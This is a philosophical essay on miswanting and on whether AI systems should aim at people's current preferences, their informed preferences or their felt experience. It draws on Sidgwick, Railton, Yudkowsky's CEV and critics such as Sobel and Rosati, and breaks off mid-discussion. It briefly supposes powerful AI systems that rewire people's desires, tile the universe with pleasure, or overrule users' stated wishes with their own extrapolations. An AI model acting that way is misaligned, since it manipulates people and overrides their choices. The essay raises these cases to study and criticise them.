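# Miswanting and Informed Preferences as a Target for AI Alignment

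## What the question is and the ideas it needs

Miswanting means wanting something because of a mistaken prediction of how much one will like it. The psychologists Gilbert and Wilson (2000), in *Miswanting*, used the word for the common case in which people get what they asked for and like it less than they expected. The idea matters for the proposal that AI systems should aim at what people would want if they were fully informed. If people are poor judges of what will make them happy, that proposal may be flawed, and it may be better to ignore wants and aim at how people feel.

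### A job in another city

Suppose a surveyor in Aberdeen asks an AI system for advice about a job offer in London that pays a third more. She wants the job because she has felt flat for a year and believes the money and the city will fix that for good. She takes it, and the first weeks are as good as she hoped. A year later she has a nicer home and a longer commute, she has stopped noticing the salary, and she feels about as happy as she did in Aberdeen. What should the AI have aimed for when she asked?

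It could have aimed at her current preference. A current preference is what a person wants now, as shown by choices, ratings or statements. That evening she wanted to go to London. An adviser with this aim has done its job once it has helped her negotiate the salary and find somewhere to live, however the year turns out.

It could instead have aimed at her informed preference, which is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. Those facts include rents and train times. They also seem to include the fact that after a year she will feel much as she does now. An adviser with this aim has to work out what she would choose if she could see that year in advance, and she might choose to stay.

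Her informed preference may also be to go. Even if she knew that the lift in mood would fade, she might still take the job because the salary would pay for her father's care, or because she would rather work on large buildings than small ones and does not mind being no happier for it. Informed preference therefore differs from another target, felt experience, which is how good or bad her life feels while she is living it. If Aberdeen would feel slightly better month by month, an adviser that aims at experience would steer her towards Aberdeen, even if she would pick London knowing everything. Learning that the move will not make her happier exposes a mistake behind what she wants now, but it does not settle whether the adviser should instead follow her better-informed wants or her feelings.

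An AI system's alignment target is what its designers want it to pursue on people's behalf, as distinct from the method of getting it to do so. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. His candidates for the target are instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (those shown in behaviour), informed preferences, well-being and moral values. An AI that follows informed preferences does, in his words, "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed". Felt experience is a narrow reading of well-being, since Gabriel notes that most accounts also include things like health, education and relationships.

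Value learning means inferring from behaviour, ratings or statements what a system should pursue for people. In one family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, programmers give the system examples of behaviour instead of writing down a goal, and the system looks for a goal that the behaviour would serve well. Such a system might observe that the surveyor has searched for London jobs for months and turned down a couple of local offers, and infer that she values living in London. That correctly describes what she is trying to get, but it also copies her mistake about what London will do for her. A person could therefore think that informed preference is the right target and still doubt that any machine could learn it from data like this.

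### Wanting as a prediction

An affective forecast is a person's prediction of how a future event will make them feel. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, break such forecasts into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how intense it will be and how long it will last. The surveyor was right that she would be pleased and, as far as one can tell, right about the emotion, but she was wrong about how long it would last. Wilson and Gilbert also use a new job as an example. They write that it helps to know the first day will be happy, but before committing to a lifetime as a tax attorney, it helps more to know how happy and for how long. They call the most common error the impact bias, which is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.

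Someone could mispredict their feelings without wanting the wrong things. Gilbert and Wilson's 2000 chapter connects the two. They write that liking a thing is a matter of the feelings it gives us, and that to want it is to make "a prediction of liking". On their account, a man who says he wants a doughnut is reporting that he feels less good than he might and that he expects the doughnut to fix it. If they are right, a want can be wrong in the way a weather forecast can. This is a strong claim because people ordinarily think of beliefs as true or false and of desires as wise or foolish, while on this account a desire includes a belief that can turn out to be false.

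A person miswants, then, when what they want differs from what they would like if they got it. People can miswant by dreading something as well as by pursuing it. The surveyor would have miswanted just as much if she had turned London down for fear of loneliness that would have passed within a month.

Which part of a forecast matters most depends on how big the want is. A doughnut only has to be enjoyable while someone is eating it. According to Gilbert and Wilson, people want a promotion, a wedding or a degree because they think the emotional rewards will last long enough to justify the effort. In these bigger decisions, the forecast of how long the feeling will last matters most, and bad advice does the most harm.

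Gilbert and Wilson describe three ways in which a want can go wrong, and the surveyor could have made any of these mistakes. She may have imagined the wrong event, expecting to spend her evenings at the theatre when she would spend them stuck on a train. She may have pictured London accurately but been wrong about herself, underestimating how much she depends on seeing the same four friends every week. Or she may have misread a feeling. If the offer came on the afternoon her father had good news from the hospital, some of the warmth she felt about London was relief about him. Trying out the commute for a week would do much to correct a false picture of the city, but it is much less obvious what would correct a false picture of herself or a mistake about the cause of a feeling.

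### What today's models learn from

AI training targets people's current preferences by default, because those are what their ratings record. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how companies collect such comparisons from paid workers and from ordinary users, who may also give a thumbs up or thumbs down. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, call RLHF the dominant technical approach to aligning AI with human values.

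Ratings are now one of several things used to train models. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from a single pipeline in 2022 to recipes that train many specialist models and merge them, and Lambert says that the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Developers' written aims also go beyond what users like. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, explains helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and distinguishes it from pleasing the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the constitution's values as the aim of the later stages of training, and it lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve the models. Whatever the written aim, a rating records what somebody approves of when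 they give it. The surveyor would have pressed thumbs up on the night of the offer, a year before she could have known whether the advice was good.

### The argument, and where it stops

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects the view that preferences are basic to alignment, but it states that view clearly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives it as the thesis that a system aligned to one person should act so as to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. The thesis as worded does not settle whether "preferences" means what the surveyor wants tonight or what she would want if she knew how the year would go. Miswanting makes that a practical matter, and the argument from it runs like this:

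1. People misforecast their feelings. When they predict how an event will make them feel, they are often wrong, most commonly by expecting too much of it.
2. Wants rest on those forecasts. People want things, to a considerable extent, because of how they expect to feel once they have them.
3. A want that rests on a mistaken forecast is a poor guide to what a system should do for the person who has it.
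4. So people's current wants are a poor alignment target.

The premise that wants rest on forecasts has a stronger and a weaker version. The 2000 chapter gives the stronger one, that wanting just is predicted liking. Wilson and Gilbert's short 2005 article, *Affective Forecasting*, says only that decisions about whom to marry or what career to pursue depend "at least in part" on such predictions. Their earlier review of the same title states this as an assumption. The weaker version is enough to support the argument, since an error in the forecast will affect any choice that depends on it even a little. But the conclusion then applies only to the part of a want that rests on a forecast. If the surveyor wanted London partly for the salary's effect on her mood and partly to pay for her father's care, only the first reason is in doubt.

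People tend to leave out the premise about mistaken forecasts and poor guidance, probably because it seems too obvious to state. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the more general point that when a person's expressed preference rests on factually mistaken beliefs, it may not match what they would desire with more accurate information. That is a good reason to distrust the surveyor's current want. But her want counts as mistaken because it differs from what she would want if she knew better, which is her informed preference. Read this way, the argument is a reason to move from current preferences to informed ones, so it can hardly also be a reason to give up the informed ones.

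On another reading, her want is mistaken simply because London will not feel as good as she expects, whatever she would choose if she knew. This reading makes felt experience the standard, and so assumes that how her life feels is what an adviser should care about. The discovery that people misjudge their feelings does not support that assumption, and anyone who favours informed preference will want an argument for it.

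The four steps therefore count against current preference and leave informed preference where it was. To reach informed preference, a critic has to add something. Three further claims could do the work:

- the errors are large;
- the errors survive full information;
- the errors stop a machine from learning the corrected target.

The stakes depend on how large people's forecasting errors are. If their forecasts are only slightly out, what the surveyor wants now is nearly the same as what she would want with full knowledge, and an adviser can act on her stated wishes with little harm. If forecasts about most big decisions are badly out, a system that aims at informed preferences will have to overrule much of what people ask for, and they may not recognise the result as theirs. Large errors don't refute informed preference as an ideal, because a large correction can still be right, but they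 make any fault in the correction much more harmful.

The claim that the errors survive full information directly challenges the ideal of informed preferences. Suppose the surveyor reads everything available about the firm, the neighbourhood and the people who made the same move before her, and still expects London to make her happy for good. Her informed preference then contains the mistake that the information was supposed to remove. Whether this could happen depends partly on what counts as information. If "all the relevant facts" includes how she will feel in a year, she cannot, by definition, be wrong about it, but she easily could be if it includes only facts about London and the job. In an awkward intermediate case, she accepts the fact about her future feelings as true, as a smoker accepts the figures on lung cancer, and still wants London just as much as before.

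The claim about learning is that informed preference may be the right target, but nobody could build a system that finds it. A machine's evidence is the surveyor's searches, ratings and messages, all of which she produced while holding the mistaken forecast. Her job applications look the same whether she wants London for itself or wants to stop feeling flat and believes that moving there will fix that. The adviser should suggest trying something else only in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, it would need another source of information, such as reports of how people like her felt after moving, or a reliable model of how forecasts go wrong. If no such source is good enough, a system built to serve her informed preference will in practice serve her current one, which rests on the mistaken forecast.

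## The case for aiming at what people would want if fully informed

Philosophers worked out the idea of an informed preference more than a century before anyone proposed it as a target for machines, and disappointed wants were one of their reasons. Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1874) starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that a man calls whatever he desires "good". Sidgwick objected that people often get what they desire and find it worse than it looked, which is now called miswanting. The thing they desired may be a "Dead Sea apple" that turns to dust and ashes when bitten, though more often it is partly what they expected and still falls well short. He concluded that what a person desires is only what appears good to them.

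### A perfect forecast

Sidgwick kept the link between good and desire but changed which desires count. On this interpretation, something is good for a person if they would desire it, supposing they thought they could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like. He included the emotional part because of cases like the man who drinks champagne that he knows will disagree with him. The man foresees the bad effects, Sidgwick wrote, but they are not "fore-felt", so they do too little to change what he wants now. With an intellectual forecast, the surveyor in Aberdeen would know that moving to London will make her happier only for a while. An emotional forecast would also let her feel, on the night of the offer, what an ordinary Tuesday in London will be like a year later.

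A thing can be as good as expected and still be a bad choice because of its consequences. Sidgwick therefore widened the account to define a person's good on the whole as what they would now desire if they foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of every course open to them. He rejected the simpler test of whether the person later regrets the choice, because some choices change what people want. A man may live out "the life of a contented pig" without regret when he might have been something better. An AI system that evaluates its advice by how satisfied people are later has the same problem, since it could score well by getting them to want less.

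Sidgwick found it somewhat paradoxical to suppose that people mean something so elaborate by a person's good. He allowed it as an admissible interpretation, but thought it closer to common sense to say that we rationally ought to pursue our good, which no fact about our desires could establish. Later philosophers mostly kept the elaborate definition but dropped the claim about what we rationally ought to do. The result is a full-information account, on which a person's informed preferences determine what is good for them.

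Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposed a procedure for testing desires against information, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. A person confronts a desire with the relevant information repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nothing else may influence the outcome. Brandt ruled out the prestige of a therapist, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and induced moods such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in somebody else's values. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it, and irrational if it would not survive. Brandt proposed that philosophers could then talk about what people rationally desire instead of what is good.

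The repetition addresses the same problem as Sidgwick's emotional forecast. Reading once that the commute takes an hour may not dampen the surveyor's enthusiasm, but picturing it morning after morning might. Brandt admitted, however, that some desires, learned early and firmly, would resist any amount of repetition and so count as rational by his definition. Sennett objects that the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers, or of an alcoholic who has lost family, job and friends, would then count as rational. This result is awkward, but it is less damaging for miswanting, because the surveyor is mistaken about something and the alcoholic need not be. Brandt himself preferred happiness to the satisfaction of desire as an account of welfare, so one can accept his test for desires without accepting informed preference as the target.

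### Why the ideal self gives advice

Most later writers discuss Peter Railton's version. In *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings, and no failures in reasoning from ends to means. Lonnie-Plus knows that clear liquids would soon make Lonnie feel better, though Lonnie would find them distasteful at first. Clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, even though he wants milk.

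Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if Lonnie-Plus were about to find himself in Lonnie's actual condition, rather than what Lonnie-Plus himself wants to drink. He does this because becoming fully informed changes a person, and some of their new wants make no sense for anyone else. In Railton's example, Lonnie-Plus does not want more information because he already has it all, but Lonnie could badly use some. Similarly, a fully informed surveyor would not want to spend a trial week in London, since she already knows how it would go. An adviser that copied this want would tell the real surveyor not to bother with the trial, even though the trial may be the most useful thing she could do.

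Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives another example, in which an uneducated labourer's ideal self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems. That self's wish to tackle a hard problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. Railton's revision avoids this problem by making the ideal self an advisor, whose wishes count only when they are wishes for the actual person in their actual situation.

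Railton thought that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his dehydration, his tastes and the drinks available. These facts also explain the advisor's wishes, which do not themselves make the liquids good for him. Railton compares the advisor to an ideally informed physicist who puts the chance of some radioactive decay at one in five. The physicist gives that figure because it is the chance, and the chance would be the same if the physicist did not exist. This should encourage anyone hoping to build a system along these lines, because the system could help Lonnie a good deal by noticing that he is dehydrated, without having to create an all-knowing version of him.

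### What the account has in its favour

The account's first attraction is that it ties a person's good to what can move that person. In another article from 1986, Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage them at all, even if they were rational and aware. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* gives the example of Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to tell Ann that these things are nevertheless good for her in themselves. A full-information account implies that they are only if she would want them, for herself as she is, once she knew everything about them.

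The connection also works in practice. Suppose the surveyor suspects that a few striking features of London have carried her away. According to Railton, learning that she would still want herself to want the job if she were fully informed would presumably ease that worry. If she learned that she would not, she would presumably count that against taking the job. Railton was describing how people ordinarily respond to such news. He did not claim that the desire would vanish or that logic requires her to give it up.

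This attraction is a weaker argument against targeting felt experience than it may seem. Fanciullo argues that Railton's remark supports only the modest requirement that a person must have some positive feeling in connection with a thing for it to be good for them. If the remark required people to value the thing itself, nothing could be good for infants or cats, who don't seem capable of valuing anything. Fanciullo also does not find it alienating to tell someone whose life is full of enjoyment that the enjoyment is good for them, even if they don't value it. The worry about alienation is a good reason to reject targets that ignore how people respond, but it does not show that informed wants are a better target than feelings.

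The second attraction is that the account filters out mistakes. Railton observed that wants often reflect ignorance or confusion, and that his present desire for something does little to recommend it if he would wish he had never sought it once he knew more. Other targets can also correct mistakes. An adviser that aimed at how the surveyor feels would correct her error about London, but it would count her other reasons only so far as they affected her mood. The full-information account is distinctive because it corrects her beliefs and leaves her to decide, in light of them, what matters to her.

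The reply to the worry about miswanting is that a mistaken affective forecast is a false belief about the future, and informed preferences are those that remain once false beliefs are removed. On this view, studies showing how badly people predict their feelings are evidence about the gap between current and informed preferences, and the larger the gap, the stronger the case for aiming at the informed ones. Railton had already allowed for such a gap, pointing out that most human evolution took place in conditions unlike today's, so what people tend to pursue may well differ from what would please them most.

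Railton also thought that experience brings people's wants somewhat closer to what they would want if fully informed. In his story Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, then buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and feels better. After several trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without knowing why. Railton called this process unreliable, and thought it was not rare for people to live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most basic interests. It should work best for things that happen often and show their effects quickly, such as thirst, and less well for the surveyor's move to London, which he may make only once.

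The reply succeeds if the only thing wrong with a miswant is a false belief. But Sidgwick wrote that people can yield to a desire even while they are aware that the satisfaction it promises is an illusion. More facts won't help these people, because they already have the ones that matter, so the emotional part of Sidgwick's forecast and the repetition in Brandt's method are very important to the defence. An account that requires vivid realisation as well as true beliefs can deal with such cases, but its informed person is then much less like someone who has merely read the facts.

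### How the idea reached AI

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) brought this idea into discussions of what a superintelligent machine should do. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is inside, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. The example is the simplest form of the reply to miswanting, because Fred needs only one fact to correct his choice.

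His proposal was that a superintelligence should act on the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind, or CEV. He summed this up in a sentence that he called poetic, and then explained it clause by clause. It is what we would wish:

- if we "knew more". With the facts corrected, Fred asks for box B.
- if we "thought faster". Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way, and prefer it, after another week's thought. Yudkowsky includes thinking more intelligently as well as for longer.
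- if we "were more the people we wished we were". Fred decides to kill Steve and sincerely says it is to protect others, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified at the plan. Killing Steve is therefore not part of his volition.
- if we "had grown up farther together". People develop in company, so the extrapolation should include how they would influence one another and should not treat each as if alone in a padded cell.
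- where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". If the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made, the system should leave the options open.
- where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.
- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". People may want some of their own desires left out of the calculation.
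- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted". The procedure may rewrite or even replace itself if that is what people would want.

Correcting a misforecast requires only the first clause of CEV, or perhaps the first two. The other clauses alter a person's character, combine people's wishes or let the procedure change itself, and each raises problems unrelated to predicting feelings. One can therefore hold that an adviser should aim at the surveyor's informed preference while rejecting most of CEV.

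Yudkowsky was wary of extrapolating too far from the actual person. He called an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, medium-distance if they would first need long education and argument, and long-distance if they would find it incomprehensible. He proposed that, as distance increased, the system's reasons to act should weaken faster than its reasons to hold back. If our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it may be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. He wanted an early system to stop guessing and either call a programmer or shut down when the extrapolation became too chaotic.

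Yudkowsky set a much stricter limit for people helping other people. A helpful friend should not go beyond what the other person would readily accept, because our guesses about each other are unreliable and we are too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. He thought different precautions apply to a machine powerful enough to grant any wish. The adviser in Aberdeen is more like the friend. It should tell the surveyor that the lift in mood will probably fade, and if she still wants to go, help her go.

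Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a site for explaining alignment ideas, lists only three changes to an individual: knowing more, considering more arguments, and having more self-knowledge and to some degree more self-control. It leaves out growing up together. In its everyday example, a friend asks for orange juice, but the fridge contains only lemonade, so the host brings that. The restatement is also more cautious about when to use CEV. It recommends giving the first advanced AI a limited task and leaving CEV for a later system, because an open-ended mission is harder to make safe and terms like "know more" are hard to specify.

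Arbital also considers a person with circular pizza preferences, who would pick onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. One reasonable way to help is to work out which slice they would enjoy most. But if they are a vegetarian, giving them pepperoni would not help, even if it would taste best. Expected enjoyment can be used to choose among things the person is willing to have, but not to overrule what they care about. Someone who took felt experience as the target would have to explain why giving them pepperoni is wrong, presumably by pointing to how the vegetarian would feel on finding out.

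Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued for the same general approach from psychology. They first considered simpler goals for a very powerful machine that takes its instructions literally. Told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds repeating a single delightful experience. Told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground, if that were the easiest way to satisfy them. Sidgwick's contented pig is a milder case of the same problem, and his answer applies here too. What counts is what people would want now if they could see the result, and few would choose the rewiring.

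Muehlhauser and Helm then presented evidence that people do not know their own desires well. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues in 2005, men looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, and asked him to explain his choice. Very few noticed. Some praised the woman's smile when the woman they had chosen looked solemn. Muehlhauser and Helm also cited brain research that distinguishes a habit system, which repeats whatever worked before, from a goal-directed system, which represents the outcomes of actions. They suggested that the goal-directed system might contain a more consistent set of values than people's behaviour shows. They recommended ideal preferences as a promising approach because extrapolation may remove contradictions from people's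 values, make them simpler, leave room for moral progress and make different people's values more alike.

None of these experiments required anyone to predict a feeling. They are good evidence that people's choices and explanations are poor guides to what they value, which counts against using current preferences as a target. They are weaker evidence for using informed preferences, because a system would have to extrapolate those from what people choose and say, and someone who defends a choice he never made provides little reliable information. Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledged much of this difficulty and left open how to extract a coherent set of values from the brain and how much harm an imperfect extrapolation would do.

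By 2020 informed preference had become one of several possible targets, and it is fourth of the six on Gabriel's list. A system that aimed at any of the first three, which are the surveyor's instructions, her intentions and her past behaviour, would repeat her mistake about London. Informed preference is the first target that corrects the mistake and, unlike the two after it, still depends ultimately on what she herself would want.

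More recent writing tends to use the ideal of informed preference to criticise existing methods. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, Li (2026) faults current training for relying on revealed preferences, which may differ from informed ones. Li favours giving systems more of the reasons and circumstances behind people's choices, and involving the groups that a system affects, rather than calculating informed preferences.

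### A theory of the good and a procedure for a machine

Railton was saying what a person's good consists in. Someone designing an adviser makes a different claim, that it will serve people well if it estimates what they would want with better information and follows that estimate. Arbital has separate pages for extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means and for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as something to build. The two claims are easy to confuse, but they face different objections.

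A theory of the good has to give the right answer in every case, including strange ones. Its defenders must reply to David Sobel, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and David Velleman, who have argued that full information yields no single answer, or none with authority over the actual person. They must also avoid circularity. Shemmer points out that wanting something for another person is not the same as wanting what is good for them, as when John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. An ideal self might likewise want things of the actual self for its own purposes. Defenders could require the ideal self to be benevolent, but to be benevolent is to want someone's well-being, which is what the theory was meant to explain. The theory need not show that anyone could calculate the answer, just as a definition of health can be correct even if no doctor can measure health exactly.

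Circularity is a much smaller problem for a procedure than for a theory of a person's good. A designer can tell a system to consider what a well-informed, benevolent friend would advise, and rely on the system's ordinary grasp of benevolence without defining it. Gaps are also less serious for a procedure. If there is no fact about which of two lives the surveyor would choose with full information, a theory of her good is incomplete, but an adviser can still describe both lives and let her choose. Arbital recommends much the same approach for humanity as a whole: a system should act on what people would agree about, such as not wanting a machine to destroy them, and not interfere in matters such as their choice of pizza toppings.

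But the theory removes false forecasts by definition, which a procedure cannot do. The adviser has to predict how London will feel to the surveyor more accurately than she can, and then predict what she would choose if she knew. If it gets either prediction wrong and acts on the result, it replaces her mistake with its own, which she will probably find harder to notice.

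## The case that full information gives no authoritative answer

Between 1988 and 1995, the philosophers David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published attacks on full-information accounts. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel wrote that all four had thought full information was meant to provide a perfect forecast, the kind Sidgwick described, and had doubted that anyone could have one for every life open to them.

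A psychologist who finds that people predict their feelings badly may hope to teach them to do better. The philosophers asked whether even an unbiased mind could consider all the forecasts together, and whether its wishes would settle what is good for an ordinary person. If the surveyor in Aberdeen knew exactly how every month in London would feel, some of the philosophers' objections would disappear. The remaining objections would be more serious for anyone choosing an alignment target, because better forecasting would not resolve them.

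### Knowing a life from the inside

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that the approach cannot work. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. What is good for a person depends on how their fully informed self would rank the lives open to them.
2. Nobody can rank some of those lives properly without knowing what they are like from the inside.
3. No single self could know all of them from the inside and still judge them properly.
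4. So there are lives that the fully informed self cannot rank, and no fact about its wishes can settle how good they are.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which Sobel defended by considering ways to supply the knowledge. The simplest is to describe each life to the ideal self, but he thought that descriptions fail for experiences unlike anything the listener has had. For example, a man without children can read every study of parenthood and interview a hundred parents and still not know what being a parent is like.

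The ideal self could instead live the lives one after another, but then the earlier lives would change how it experiences the later ones. Sobel's example was an Amish woman who does not know what other ways of life society has to offer. Not knowing is part of what her life is like, so someone who has already lived another way cannot experience it as she does. Sobel also pointed out that a person who has had a first kiss can never find out what a different first kiss would have been like.

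It might help if the ideal self forgot each life before living the next, then got all the memories back at the end. Sobel had two objections. First, the self that remembers everything has an outlook it didn't have during any of the lives, and suddenly recalling a devout life from that outlook may be nothing like having lived it. Second, the self might go mad. One can stipulate that it stays sane, but a mind that stays sane with hundreds of lifetimes in its memory may be too unlike the surveyor's for its tastes to be evidence of hers.

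The best reply is that the argument requires too much. Nobody has to live through thirty years of untreated toothache to rank them below the same thirty years without it. Sobel is probably right that some pairs of lives cannot be compared, but a theory of a person's good need not rank every pair. There may be no fact about whether the surveyor would do better as a nun or as a trapeze artist. The choice between London and Aberdeen is much easier, because she has lived in one city and could spend a month in the other without losing her ability to judge either.

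So the argument refutes the claim that informed preferences rank every possible life, but not the weaker claim that they rank most of the options people ask for advice about. It is an objection about forecasting, because the third premise would be false if a self somehow had all the forecasts. But it does not rely on people being bad at forecasting, since even a person with no biases would get only one first kiss. In 2009 Sobel still called informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, though he granted that he had not removed all the legitimate worries about them.

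He also raised a worry that perfect forecasts would not remove. After so many superb lives, the ideal self might look on the surveyor's ordinary life as we might look on our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Railton's version of the account makes this worse, because his advisor imagines being about to enter the actual person's condition, a terrible prospect for a mind with unlimited powers of thought. The verdict would reflect how much the advisor would lose and might have little to do with how good the surveyor's life is for her.

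One answer is that people generally feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, and a sound procedure would remove this effect before asking the advisor to judge. The advisor would compare the surveyor's possible lives with one another, not with its own, and so would see an improvement in her life as a gain for her. I think this answer works for anyone designing a procedure, who can choose which question to ask. It is less useful to someone defending a definition of the good, who must explain why that is the right question without already assuming that her ordinary life is worth living.

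### One judge for very different lives

Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) makes a related argument that is based on character rather than memory, the basis of Sobel's. Norlin (1995) explained it in a review by comparing lives with ice cream. Someone can try liquorice and then peach and say which is nicer, because eating liquorice does not give a person new tastes. Choosing between a life spent attending closely to other people's feelings and one spent stubbornly ignoring them is different, because it is partly a choice about which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. The argument needs three premises: a person must be of a certain sort to appreciate either life fully; the ideal advisor must appreciate both; and an advisor who could become both sorts of person at will would have no settled personality from which to prefer one life to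 the other.

Norlin thought Rosati had shown only that trying to imagine a fully informed advisor leads to vexing problems, not that such an advisor is impossible. But Shemmer thought Rosati and Sobel had defeated the usual statement of the full-information view, because experiencing an event from one point of view rules out experiencing it from a conflicting one.

Norlin also pointed out that the argument applies only if "full information" means everything there is to know about a person's options. If it means everything that this person is capable of knowing, the advisor no longer has to be a chameleon, and Rosati might accept the result. She wrote of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This reply succeeds, but an advisor limited in this way cannot correct a miswant if the surveyor is incapable of grasping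 the fact that would correct it. The limit also changes the designers' target from what the surveyor would want if she knew everything to what she would want on a calm day with good evidence, which is more modest and much easier to describe.

Rosati had another objection, about authority, which would stand even if the ideal advisor were perfectly coherent:

1. Something is good for a person only if it connects with what that person can care about.
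2. To understand every option, the ideal advisor needs emotional capacities that the actual person may lack.
3. A person who lacks those capacities may not care about what the advisor cares about, or about what the advisor wants for them.
4. So the advisor's wishes do not settle what is good for that person.

In Norlin's example, a man freely tells his friends about their faults and failures. His advisor needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, and with empathy it would want him to stop. The man lacks empathy, so he may not care that an empathetic version of himself disapproves, just as someone who hates chocolate may not care that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order the black bottom pie.

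Sarch (2010) rejects the first premise and argues that five of Rosati's arguments for tying a person's good to what they are capable of caring about all fail. If he is right, the objection fails too. But Railton's main reason for a full-information account was that a person's good must be able to engage them, and a defender who drops that requirement to answer Rosati gives up much of the reason for consulting anyone's desires.

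A more modest reply is to deny that the gap between the two selves is so wide. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) argues that Rosati assumed the account identifies a person with their current motives, and so cannot deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu counts personal ideals among those motives. If the tactless man would like to be kinder, the empathetic advisor expresses a wish he already has. This is a good answer for him and for most people, who have some idea of how they would like to be better, but not for a man who is content to be tactless. Beaulieu also argues that the changes involved in becoming fully informed are beneficial, but a defender of the account can hardly rely on that, because the account was supposed to explain what "beneficial" means.

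Everyday advice suggests that the gap between a person and their fully informed self matters only when it is large. Sobel observes that visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and that it would be odd to refuse such advice on the grounds that the desires it produced would be alien. The advice changes the visitor's knowledge but not their tastes. In Rosati's cases, learning the facts changes the person. Shemmer describes a case that doesn't involve missing capacities, in which a man's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require, and wants the actual man to convert too. From the actual man's standpoint, it would be unreasonable to convert just because he heard that his informed self had.

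Shemmer's remedy is to have the ideal self recommend only what it could justify to the person or, failing that, to someone the person has good reason to trust. The convert cannot do that, so his wish for the actual man does not count. A similar rule would suit an AI adviser. It could tell the surveyor that people who make such moves usually feel much the same a year later, and show her why, but it should not tell her that a wiser version of herself simply prefers Aberdeen. With this restriction, the objection loses most of its force against a procedure, but it still counts against the theory, because the restriction relies on a standard of good advice that does not come from anyone's informed desires. The objection does not depend on errors in forecasting, since the convert may know perfectly well how his old self would feel in church.

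### The same facts presented differently

*Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) criticizes the idea that a rational desire is one that survives vivid exposure to the facts. Facts have to reach a person in some form, such as a sentence, a number, a photograph or a story, and the same fact moves people differently in different forms. The surveyor's commute can be described as an hour each way or as about 460 hours a year, if she works 230 days, or it can be shown in a picture of a crowded platform in February. If she wants the job after reading "an hour each way" but not after seeing the picture, there seems to be no answer to what she would want given the fact, apart from the form in which she receives it.

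Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) added that a person's judgements may keep changing as they get more information, and that they might need lifetimes to learn enough. Brandt had limited the relevant information to the science of the person's own day, which would reduce how much they had to learn. Loeb thought that this made a person's good depend implausibly on when they lived. Under Brandt's limit, for example, a diet without vitamin C would have been good for a sailor until somebody discovered the vitamin.

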